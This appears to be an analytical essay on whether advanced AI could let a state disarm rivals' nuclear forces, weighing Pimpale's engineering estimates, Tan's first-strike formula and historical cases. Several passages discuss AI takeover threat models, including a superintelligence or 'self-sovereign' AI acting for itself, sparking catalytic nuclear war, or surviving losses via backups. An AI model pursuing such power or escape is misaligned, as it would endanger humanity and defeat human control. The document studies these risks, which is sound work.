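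In the footnotes, Amodei adds that nuclear-armed democracies should make their deterrents harder to defeat, but that nobody knows which measures would work against powerful AI. Even if the weapons work, he writes, an attacker might bet that the defender won't use them. He sees a drone swarm as something between a conventional and a nuclear attack, and isn't sure that a government would respond to one with nuclear weapons. He is more doubtful about retaliation for an attack on an ally than for an invasion that would remove the government itself, which is the threat nuclear weapons are best at deterring.

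Amodei's version doesn't depend on an industrial explosion. He has suggested that powerful AI might allow economic growth of 10% to 20% a year, which would make an economy between 1.6 and 2.5 times as large after five years. That is far too slow to build Shulman's tens of thousands of interceptors per missile. The drone swarms Amodei imagines range from millions to billions of drones. An economy growing at his rate could still supply the smaller ones, since Ukraine already makes millions of small drones a year.

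### OpenAI's century of undersea sensing

In February, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, asked readers to imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster. Ten years of research would then produce a century of progress, so by 2040 sensors would reach the level otherwise expected in 2130.

They compared this with the life of a submarine. The US Navy plans to replace its missile submarines with twelve boats of the Columbia class, which it expects to keep in service into the 2080s. In the thought experiment, before the last of the twelve makes its first deployment, the science of finding submarines is already 50 years beyond what the navy could have expected when the class retires. (SLDinfo's *AI and International Security* (2026), a defence commentator's reading of the paper, puts the 2040 sensors at the level expected by the end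 of this century, which understates the jump by about 30 years.)

The comparison is useful because a navy has to guess decades ahead what its submarines will face, and it assumes that science will keep advancing at its usual speed. If that assumption is wrong, the navy can't quickly replace the boats. The example applies just as well to the United States, which has no road-mobile missile launchers to fall back on, though most writers in this debate worry about whether Russia or China could adapt in time.

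Pruet and colleagues did not predict any of this. They say they avoid predicting timelines or how capable AI will become, and they present two opposite views of AI in science. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that AI might slow science by helping researchers get good predictions out of flawed theories. Microsoft's chief executive wants to fit the next 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25, the same tenfold speed-up as in the thought experiment.

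The thought experiment speeds up only submarine detection. It leaves out faster progress in quieter hulls, better decoys or ways of finding the vessels that hunt submarines. A century of progress might also improve detection less than it seems. Pimpale mentions a Chinese magnetic detector from 2017 with a range of about 6 kilometres. Because a submarine's magnetic field weakens with the cube of distance, a detector a thousand times more sensitive would reach only about 60 kilometres.

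OpenAI's example has some basis in current research. Superconducting magnetometers are extremely sensitive, but today's need so much cooling that they are hard to use at sea. AI is beginning to help researchers look for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, although Pruet and colleagues knew of no confirmed breakthrough. They list magnetic sensing as one of four areas where an advance could affect deterrence. The last column below adds a way each advance could also help the country whose deterrent is under threat.

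| Area | Example | Effect suggested by Pruet and colleagues | How it could help the defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials and stealth | Coatings that absorb radar and infrared | Aircraft and ships become harder to detect, so countries are less sure their forces would survive | The coatings could also hide missile trucks |
| Undersea sensing without sound | Quantum magnetometers in large numbers | Missile submarines become detectable | It could find attack submarines near its own coast |
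| Codebreaking | Threats to current encryption and its planned replacements | Forged messages, misunderstanding and escalation | It might read the attacker's preparations |
| Energy storage | Denser batteries for drones | Cheap drones last longer and put pressure on nuclear forces | Electric missile trucks would give off no exhaust to detect |

Each of these advances could help either side, so the list can't show who would gain overall. Denser batteries are probably the most useful to an attacker, because small underwater drones currently run out of power long before a nuclear submarine does.

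The paper draws on interviews with 18 people, including former national security adviser H. R. McMaster, former Pentagon policy chief Colin Kahl, and senior staff at the nuclear weapons laboratories. None was confident of predicting how AI would affect international security. The interviews are good evidence of what people close to American policy worry about, but they don't show whether anyone could build the sensors. Former Navy secretary Richard Danzig thought the effect on armed forces would depend less on the technology than on how well they absorbed it. If he is right, a navy could have a century's worth of new science and still take years to use it.

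Pruet and colleagues also asked whether AI could make important discoveries inside a data centre without outsiders noticing. If it could, a rival would take longer to realize it was in danger, which would lengthen any window of vulnerability. They worried that uncertainty had produced "a period of false stability", in which expensive precautions seem premature because nobody knows whether they will be needed.

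### Pimpale's feasibility estimate

Pimpale covered the engineering in much more detail. He is a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation and used to work as a tester of AI models, so his background is in AI rather than nuclear forces. His June 2026 article in AI Frontiers is a short version of his technical post on whether a disarming strike could become feasible. In the post, he mostly leaves aside whether a leader would order one.

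The scenario is set between 2032 and 2038. Either the United States or China has a clear lead in AI, and its systems can do nearly all routine office work and most programming but need not be superintelligent. If Pimpale is right, large amounts of cheap engineering could defeat deterrence without unforeseeable inventions, and with less advanced AI than Bostrom or Aschenbrenner had in mind. He thinks only the United States and China could try to neutralize deterrence this way, because no other country combines an advanced AI industry, a large defence budget and a nuclear arsenal.

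His most favourable case for the attacker is a surprise attack in peacetime, before the rival has dispersed its forces. His estimates for each part of the arsenal all assume a sufficient lead in AI.

| Part of the arsenal | Estimated result | Time to prepare | Main reason it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles in silos | The attacker destroys a large share before leaders can order a launch | Little, since most of the weapons exist | Months of secret preparation could leak |
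| Submarines at sea | The attacker might locate most of them, perhaps nearly all | 2 to 4 years | The sensors may be too hard to mass-produce |
| Missile trucks at their bases | Easy targets | Little | The rival sends them out first |
| Missile trucks on the road | Satellites could find nearly all of them at first | The technology exists, and the US plans its first launches in 2028 | The rival can cover roads within weeks or months |
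| Missiles that survive and are launched | Defences might stop almost all of a few dozen, but not an intact arsenal | 3 to 5 years | Mass production, and a buildup the rival can see |

The plan relies on missile defence to make up for failures in its other parts, so the price of missile defence matters a great deal. Pimpale suggests that AI could cut the cost of a ground-based interceptor from about $70 million to $3 million, and that 100,000 interceptors in orbit might cost about $20 billion, or $200,000 each. Harrison's cheapest version of an American shield came to about $250 billion at today's prices.

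The number of interceptors is easier to justify than the price. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimated that stopping a single North Korean missile would take more than 1,600 interceptors. If that number grows in proportion to the number of missiles, 100,000 interceptors could stop about 60 missiles launched together from the same area. This roughly matches Pimpale's conclusion that the shield could stop a few dozen missiles but not a whole arsenal.

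Pimpale bases his price estimate partly on the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28% to 48% of their spending, and administration and sales another 21% or 22%. He regards nearly all of this as mental work that AI could take over. The remaining 31% to 51% is the cost of producing what they sell, including materials and technicians' wages.

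If AI did all the research and administration for free, these companies' costs would fall by a factor of between two and about three. For the tenfold reduction Pimpale has in mind, production costs would also have to fall by roughly 70% to 80%. He points out that production costs and suppliers' prices both include white-collar work. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is facing, can cost more than $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Most of the difference covers research and testing, which the maker has to recoup from a small number of sales.

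The star tracker shows how much mass production could save even without better AI. If research on a new interceptor cost $10 billion, it would add $100,000 to the price of each of 100,000 interceptors, so halving the research cost would save only $50,000 on each. Manufacturing capability would matter more. Pimpale agrees that it is the biggest technical uncertainty for both interceptors and submarine sensors, because people learn much of what they know about manufacturing on the job and never write it down.

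The United States may also have too few warheads deployed. Pimpale draws on a 2006 article in which Lieber and Press calculated that a first strike on Russia would need 2,890 warheads for 799 targets. The United States has 1,770 deployed. It could load more from storage, but Russia might notice. More accurate missiles would reduce the number needed, and Pimpale expects they would also allow much smaller warheads, cutting deaths from millions to tens of thousands. That estimate assumes accuracy that no intercontinental missile has yet achieved, and it leaves out deaths from any retaliation that got through.

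Pimpale also considers what a country could demand once its rival knew it was falling behind, such as minerals, access to markets or a larger share of the resources in space. To make its promises believable, the stronger country could place older weapon designs or AI models in escrow, which the weaker one would receive if the stronger one broke the deal. The AI Frontiers article is less hopeful. It says a leading country has no incentive to join a treaty that benefits only its rival.

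### Replies and neighbouring worries

Two readers left comments below the AI Frontiers article. One called it "obviously incorrect" without giving a reason. The other thought the danger would begin well before the mid-2030s, because governments that merely believed a disarming strike was coming would shorten their decision times and prepare to launch on warning. Pimpale says much the same near the end of the article, so the second comment differs mainly in emphasis.

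Specialists made their strongest counterargument before Pimpale wrote. Stefanick had concluded that new technology would help missile submarines more than their hunters, and Sanchez had found only gradual improvement in detection. Pimpale concedes that such specialists "may well be right" about technology that both sides share, but expects AI to put one side many years ahead. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether one side will gain such a lead, and whether a defender that has fallen behind could still respond.

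Bracken (2026), a nuclear strategist, has since accepted part of Pimpale's case. In *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, he writes that AI, combined with other technologies, can now track targets that survive by moving or hiding, including submarines and many missiles. He compares this with car insurers' phone apps, which can tell from a car's movement whether a parent or a teenager is driving. But drivers agree to install these apps in return for a discount, and a submarine crew will not help an enemy track it. Bracken also thinks that no technological advantage lasts long, because rivals copy it or find something better, whereas Pimpale's scenario requires an advantage that lasts several years.

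Other specialists focus on different risks. Daryl Kimball's September editorial for the Arms Control Association is about AI distorting or rushing nuclear decisions, and doesn't discuss the loss of a second strike. He wants the nuclear powers to stop planning for prompt retaliation, which would lower the risk of a mistaken launch. Governments will find that advice much harder to accept if they believe Pimpale. In *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War* (2026), Ankit Panda worries that an AI acting for itself could start a catalytic war, in which a third party provokes two nuclear powers into fighting each other.

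### What the AI results of autumn 2026 change

All three texts appeared before AI systems produced several major research results that autumn. In November OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that multiplying two very large *n*-by-*n* matrices takes about *n*^2.25 steps. Many researchers had expected the best possible figure to be *n*². Other AI systems settled famous problems that had been open for decades. These results make it more plausible that AI will find things human experts did not expect, which was the first half of Bostrom's argument. They also weaken the view that AI can only help with routine research.

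A proof is an unusually good task for AI, however, because a computer can check it without physical tests. A sensor for detecting submarines has to work at sea, in different seasons, against crews trying to avoid it. For undersea sensing to advance ten times faster, as in OpenAI's thought experiment, AI would have to do 90% of the work almost instantly, even if the remaining 10% took no longer than it does now. If sea trials and construction take up half the time, AI can at most double the pace unless it speeds them up too.

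One of the new results applies directly to sensors. Sonar and radar systems rely heavily on the Fourier transform, which separates a signal into its frequencies. The standard method takes about *n* log *n* steps for *n* measurements. Andreas Maier's *The FFT Is Not Optimal* (December 2026) describes OpenAI's proof that about *n* √(log *n*) steps are enough and that, in the standard model of such calculations, no method can do better. For a billion measurements, log *n* is about 30 and its square root about 5.5, so the new method would be at most five or six times faster if its steps took as long as the old ones. That would be useful for processing satellite images. But according to Stefanick, a tracking program can lose a submarine among false reports even with unlimited computing power.

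AI research has also sped up. METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated in November that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research. OpenAI reported that, of the research tasks its agents received that would take a person two to four hours, they completed an estimated 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. Their success rate ranged from 79% at monitoring training runs to 25% at writing the code that serves models to users.

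Pimpale assumed that AI would keep improving at roughly its recent pace, so this suggests his dates may be too late. If the AI he describes would have arrived in mid-2035, nine years after he wrote, progress twice as fast throughout would bring it around the start of 2031. Adding the two to five years he allows for preparing an attack gives a date between 2033 and 2036, instead of between 2037 and 2040. This calculation leaves the preparation time unchanged because much of it is manufacturing and launching satellites, which METR did not measure.

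There is much less evidence that building will speed up. In November Google DeepMind announced that a humanoid robot running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. That is progress towards Shulman's robot workforce, but sorting parts is much simpler than making rocket motors, and the announcement described a proof of concept. Pimpale expects new satellites to take at least a year or two even with much better AI, and new submarines five to seven years.

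The difference between those two times favours the attacker. A country that discovered its submarines had become visible could not replace them before its rival's satellites were in place, which is the problem OpenAI raised about the Columbia class. It would have to rely on quicker measures, such as decoys.

The autumn's results also do little to support the other half of the argument, that one country will be far ahead. In December the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best Chinese model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best models released by American companies. Those companies have stronger unreleased models, so the true gap may be larger. Faster progress would also make each month matter more, but even if AI is advancing twice as fast as before, a three-month lead equals only about six months of progress at the old pace, and Pimpale's attacker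 needs at least two years just to prepare.

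## Three claims that are often treated as one

Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage by its political result, world domination. Pimpale defines it by what the leading state can do to its rivals' nuclear weapons, so a state could have the advantage in Pimpale's sense and still fail to get its way. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the phrase "conflates a lot of different things".

The claim that superintelligence could neutralize nuclear deterrence combines at least three claims: that a state would have a disarming capability, that it would be invulnerable to any remaining retaliation, and that it could use its advantage. The table shows which of these each main text argues for and which it assumes.

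| Text | Mechanism | Argues for | Assumes | Lead required | Its own words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom (2014) | Inventions nobody can foresee | Usable advantage | Disarming capability, invulnerability | Six months in one example | "probably" |
| Shulman (2023 and 2024) | Mass-produced interceptors and drones | Disarming capability, invulnerability | Usable advantage | One or two years | "might be no contest" |
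| Aschenbrenner (2024) | Sensors, drones, interceptors, new science | Disarming capability, invulnerability | Usable advantage | Months to three years | "it seems likely", then "it would simply be no contest" |
| Mitre (2025) | Cyberattack | None of the three | None | Being first | "might enable" |
| Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) | Transparent oceans, launcher tracking, missile defence | Disarming capability, invulnerability | Usable advantage | Sole control of superintelligence | "may", "might", "could" |
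| Goldstein and Salib (2025) | Aschenbrenner's sensors and drones | None, since they leave disarmament open | Usable advantage, if disarmament works | Being first to AGI | "we remain unsure" |
| *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* (2025) | A first strike plus missile defence, or gradual demands | Usable advantage over Russia and smaller powers | None | Large, with no figure | "seems plausible" |
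| *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025, revised 2026) | None given | None | All three | Deploying AGI first | "no credible threat of a second strike" |
| Amodei (2026) | Finding submarines, influencing operators, attacking satellites | Only that deterrence might fail | None | Not stated | "not totally sure" |
| Pruet and colleagues (2026) | Faster progress in undersea sensing | Part of a disarming capability | None | Not stated | "we avoid predictions" |
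| Pimpale in AI Frontiers (2026) | Cheap satellites, underwater drones and interceptors | Disarming capability, limited damage | Usable advantage | Long enough for two to five years of preparation | "a realistic possibility" |

Critics can check the ways of disarming a rival that Shulman, Aschenbrenner and Pimpale describe, but all three mostly assume that political control would follow. Confidence in these claims also has little to do with the evidence offered for them. Pimpale did the most engineering analysis and hedged his conclusion, while the most confident statement in the table comes from a paper that names no mechanism.

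### Where one claim turns into another

Goldstein and Salib begin with one country's AGI disabling "another country's nuclear arsenal". Two paragraphs later, they write that the first country with AGI would "quickly become the only nuclear armed nation" and could "dictate terms to the rest of the world". They have moved from disarming one rival to disarming all eight other nuclear powers, and then from having a nuclear monopoly to being obeyed. They write "we remain unsure" only about whether AGI could disable the weapons.

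Pimpale makes a similar jump in AI Frontiers when he concludes that a state able to disarm its rivals could "credibly threaten to win just about any war". A threat is credible only if the other side expects the state to carry it out, and few governments would believe a threat of nuclear attack over fishing rights or a tariff. Pimpale does list the nuclear taboo (leaders' reluctance to use nuclear weapons) as a separate obstacle to a first strike, and he expects smaller warheads to weaken it by reducing deaths. But fewer deaths would not persuade a leader who doesn't want to start a war.

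Aschenbrenner moved from claiming that a state could destroy a rival's deterrent to claiming that it could do so without significant casualties, which is a claim about invulnerability. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguished more carefully between "subnuclear dominance" and a "strategic monopoly". But their term "strategic monopoly" covers both upending the nuclear balance and having rivals at the leader's mercy, so they have no term for a state that could disarm its rivals but not control them.

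Some writers keep these claims separate. Pruet and colleagues argue that AI might make submarines detectable, but they list decisive advantage only as a possibility that depends on unanswered technical questions. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that a large technological lead could make it possible to destroy a rival's forces, but not with enough certainty to justify the risk to the attacker's own country.

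### What a first strike has to be worth

David Tan, a finance researcher at Macquarie University, gives a formula for this decision in the May 2026 draft of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. A first strike pays only if

V > (I + (1 − p)D) / p

where V is the value of the prize, p is the chance of destroying the rival's arsenal before it can retaliate, D is the damage if the strike fails, and I is the cost of acting. The expected prize, pV, has to exceed the expected damage plus the cost of acting. Waiting counts as zero, because deterrence preserves the status quo.

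Suppose I is 1 and D is 100. At a 50% chance of success, the prize would have to be worth more than 102, which is slightly more than the damage from a failed strike. At 90% the threshold is about 12, and at 99% it is about 2.

Each of the three claims concerns a different variable in the formula. A better disarming capability raises p, more protection against retaliation lowers D, and a more usable advantage raises V. Evidence that AI can find submarines is therefore evidence about p, not about how much a disarmed rival would concede.

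Tan assumes that governments are risk-neutral, so they would accept a 10% chance of catastrophe for a prize worth slightly more than 12% of the damage. Real leaders would probably be far more cautious. If they counted the loss of their country as 10,000 instead of 100, the prize would have to be worth about 102 even with a 99% chance of success.

They would also have to trust the estimate of p, although nobody can rehearse the attack. If D is 100 and the prize is worth 5, a strike has an expected gain of about 3 if p is really 99%, but an expected loss of 6.5 if p is really 90%.

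Waiting may not be free either. If a government expects a loss of W from doing nothing, perhaps because its rival will soon be able to disarm it, the threshold falls to

V > (I + (1 − p)D − W) / p

At a 90% chance of success, a W of 10 cuts the threshold from about 12 to about 1. Pruet and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about attacks on a leading country's AI. If AI improves gradually, the country that is behind has little reason to attack, but if a new system could suddenly give the leader a decisive advantage, a pre-emptive attack might look less harmful than waiting.

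Tan uses the formula to contrast a nuclear standoff with the AGI race, where, he writes, "there is no credible threat of a second strike". For support he refers to an earlier section, where he says only that the first country with AGI would dominate every field and cites Bostrom's 2014 book. Bostrom never explained how a superintelligence would defeat a nuclear arsenal, so Tan's claim about a second strike is an assumption.

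The assumption matters to Tan's main result, which is that fear of losing the race leads countries to deploy AGI however bad a failure would be. In his model, a country rushes to deploy when the prize exceeds

I / ((1 − 2S)q)

where q is the chance that the AI works as intended and S is the share of the benefits that goes to the country that comes second. He sets S close to zero because he expects that country to lose its sovereignty. With I at 1 and q at 50%, the threshold is then 2. If S were 0.4, the threshold would be 10, and if S were 0.5, no prize would be large enough. A country whose missiles still worked would probably keep its independence and much of its economy, so S could be well above zero and the race much less urgent.

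### The American monopoly

The Modern War Institute notes that officials and experts often compare superintelligence to the first years of the nuclear age, including the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949. Bostrom thought the United States may have had a decisive military advantage in those years, or been able to get one. He wrote that it could, in theory, have used its monopoly to bring the world under a single authority. One way was to build up its arsenal and threaten to destroy any Soviet nuclear programme, as Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann suggested. The other was to negotiate for an international body with sole control of nuclear weapons. Washington tried a version of this in 1946 with the Baruch Plan, which Stalin rejected.

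Bostrom and Winter-Levy agree that the advantage went largely unused, but they draw different lessons. Winter-Levy thinks political and moral concerns like those of American leaders in the 1940s might also restrain a state with superintelligence. Bostrom pointed out that human organizations are often unsure of their situation, badly coordinated and reluctant to gamble everything. He thought a superintelligent AI might not be held back by any of these things. Both could be right, since Winter-Levy is discussing governments and Bostrom an AI that decides for itself. It is harder to say what would happen if a government let its AI make the decision.

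Both may also overrate the advantage. The United States had two bombs at the end of 1945, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. In May 1949, a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon studied a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. The committee estimated that the attack could kill as many as 2.7 million people, but did not expect it to force a surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe. The monopoly also did not prevent the Soviet blockade of West Berlin in 1948, to which the Americans responded by flying in food and coal.

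The United States was therefore safe from nuclear retaliation but could not disarm the Soviet army. Its experience is good evidence that a few dozen bombs are not enough to dictate terms to a great power. It is weaker evidence of what a government with thousands of accurate warheads could demand from a rival that had lost its own.

### How much damage is too much

A country is rarely completely safe from retaliation, so its leader has to decide how much would be tolerable. Past officials set very different thresholds. In the 1960s, McNamara's Pentagon judged that the ability to kill a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry would be enough to deter Moscow. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, wrote in 1969 that real leaders would regard even one hydrogen bomb on one of their cities as a catastrophic blunder.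 If a missile shield let eight warheads through, the damage to the attacker would be well below McNamara's threshold but far above Bundy's.

Supporters and critics of damage limitation disagree about D in Tan's formula. Suppose an attacker has a 90% chance of complete success, and a failure would leave the rival with a tenth of its weapons. If a tenth of the weapons does a tenth of the harm, D falls from 100 to 10 and the threshold falls from about 12 to about 2. If the first few cities account for most of what a leader fears to lose, D might fall only to 90, and the threshold would still be about 11. The same improvement in AI could therefore make a strike attractive on the first view but barely change its appeal on the second.

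Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours found it persuasive that an attack with five weapons is very different from one with 300. That difference gives a leader a strong reason to strike first if an attack is coming anyway and striking would reduce it from 300 weapons to five. But in peacetime the alternative to five explosions is none, so damage limitation is a much better argument for striking in a crisis than for a surprise attack.

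Limiting damage might also help a country win disputes without fighting. Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which countries bid by accepting more risk of nuclear war. A country that expected to lose two cities instead of twenty could bid higher. But its rival might care much more about the outcome. Kim Jong Un, for example, would probably risk more to stay in power than any American president would to remove him.

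### After the rival is disarmed

Winter-Levy cites Vietnam and Afghanistan to show that even complete technological superiority may not produce political control. The United States lost both wars after years of fighting, although its forces were far more advanced than their opponents.

One weakness of the comparison is that nuclear-armed countries protected America's opponents in both wars. The United States held back from invading North Vietnam partly because it feared war with China or the Soviet Union. The Taliban's leaders sheltered in Pakistan, which the United States was not going to invade. A state that had disarmed every rival would have less reason to hold back. Robots and automated surveillance might also reduce an occupier's casualties, and American deaths did much to turn the public against the war in Vietnam.

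Still, neither nuclear weapons nor better technology would have solved the main problem in Afghanistan, where the US-backed government collapsed within weeks as American troops left. Governing another country is about the most demanding use of military superiority. A state that only wanted a rival to shut down its data centres might find its advantage much easier to use.

The advantage also has to last. Fearon notes that disabling a rival's command system would be temporary, so the attacker would then have to attack physically or overthrow the government. Even destroyed weapons can be rebuilt. After a one-sided victory by the United States and its allies in the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had to accept weapons inspections under heavy sanctions. The United States still didn't know whether Iraq was disarmed, and in 2003 it invaded over weapons that Iraq no longer had.

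Frelinger and Mueller describe the AGI race as driven by the expectation of an "overwhelming and enduring" advantage. A state that kept pulling ahead could perhaps watch a defeated rival closely enough to stop it rearming. But that would require superiority for years, whereas a first strike requires it for only a day.

### Attackers who care less about losses

All of this assumes an attacker that badly wants to keep its cities. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* points out that an attacker needs a smaller advantage if it cares less about its losses, can rebuild easily, or is willing to gamble.

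Rearranging Tan's formula shows how large the effect could be. The chance of success that an attacker needs is

p = (I + D) / (V + D)

Suppose an attacker gains 12 if it succeeds and loses 1 by acting, whatever the outcome. If it values its possible further losses at 100, it needs a 90% chance of success. If it values them at 10, it needs 50%, and at 1 it needs only about 15%. This is a serious problem for the specialists' case, much of which assumes that an attacker needs near-perfect success. An attacker indifferent to its losses would not need to be invulnerable and could manage with a rather poor ability to disarm its opponent.

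An AI acting for itself is the clearest example, since it could restore itself from backups. But it would need industry that survived and could run without people. Today a handful of factories, most of them in Taiwan, make nearly all the most advanced chips, and people still run the power stations. An AI that lost those factories and workers could not replace its hardware, even with backups. The argument therefore applies mainly after robots have taken over most of industry, which is also when the interceptors and drones in Shulman's account would exist.

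There is less evidence that human rulers would be so indifferent. In 1957 Mao Zedong told a meeting of communist leaders in Moscow that if a nuclear war killed half of humanity, the other half would survive and imperialism would be gone. Yet after China tested its first bomb in 1964, it promised never to use nuclear weapons first.

A rival can also threaten what the ruler does value. In 1980 President Carter approved a nuclear strategy that put more emphasis on targeting the Soviet leadership and its means of control, partly on the theory that Soviet leaders cared more about their power than about their people. This strategy would be harder to use against a ruler in a very deep bunker whose factories and army no longer needed people.

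Such a ruler might not have to disarm anyone. In Fearon's auction, a government that could bear to lose cities might outbid a rival with equally good weapons.
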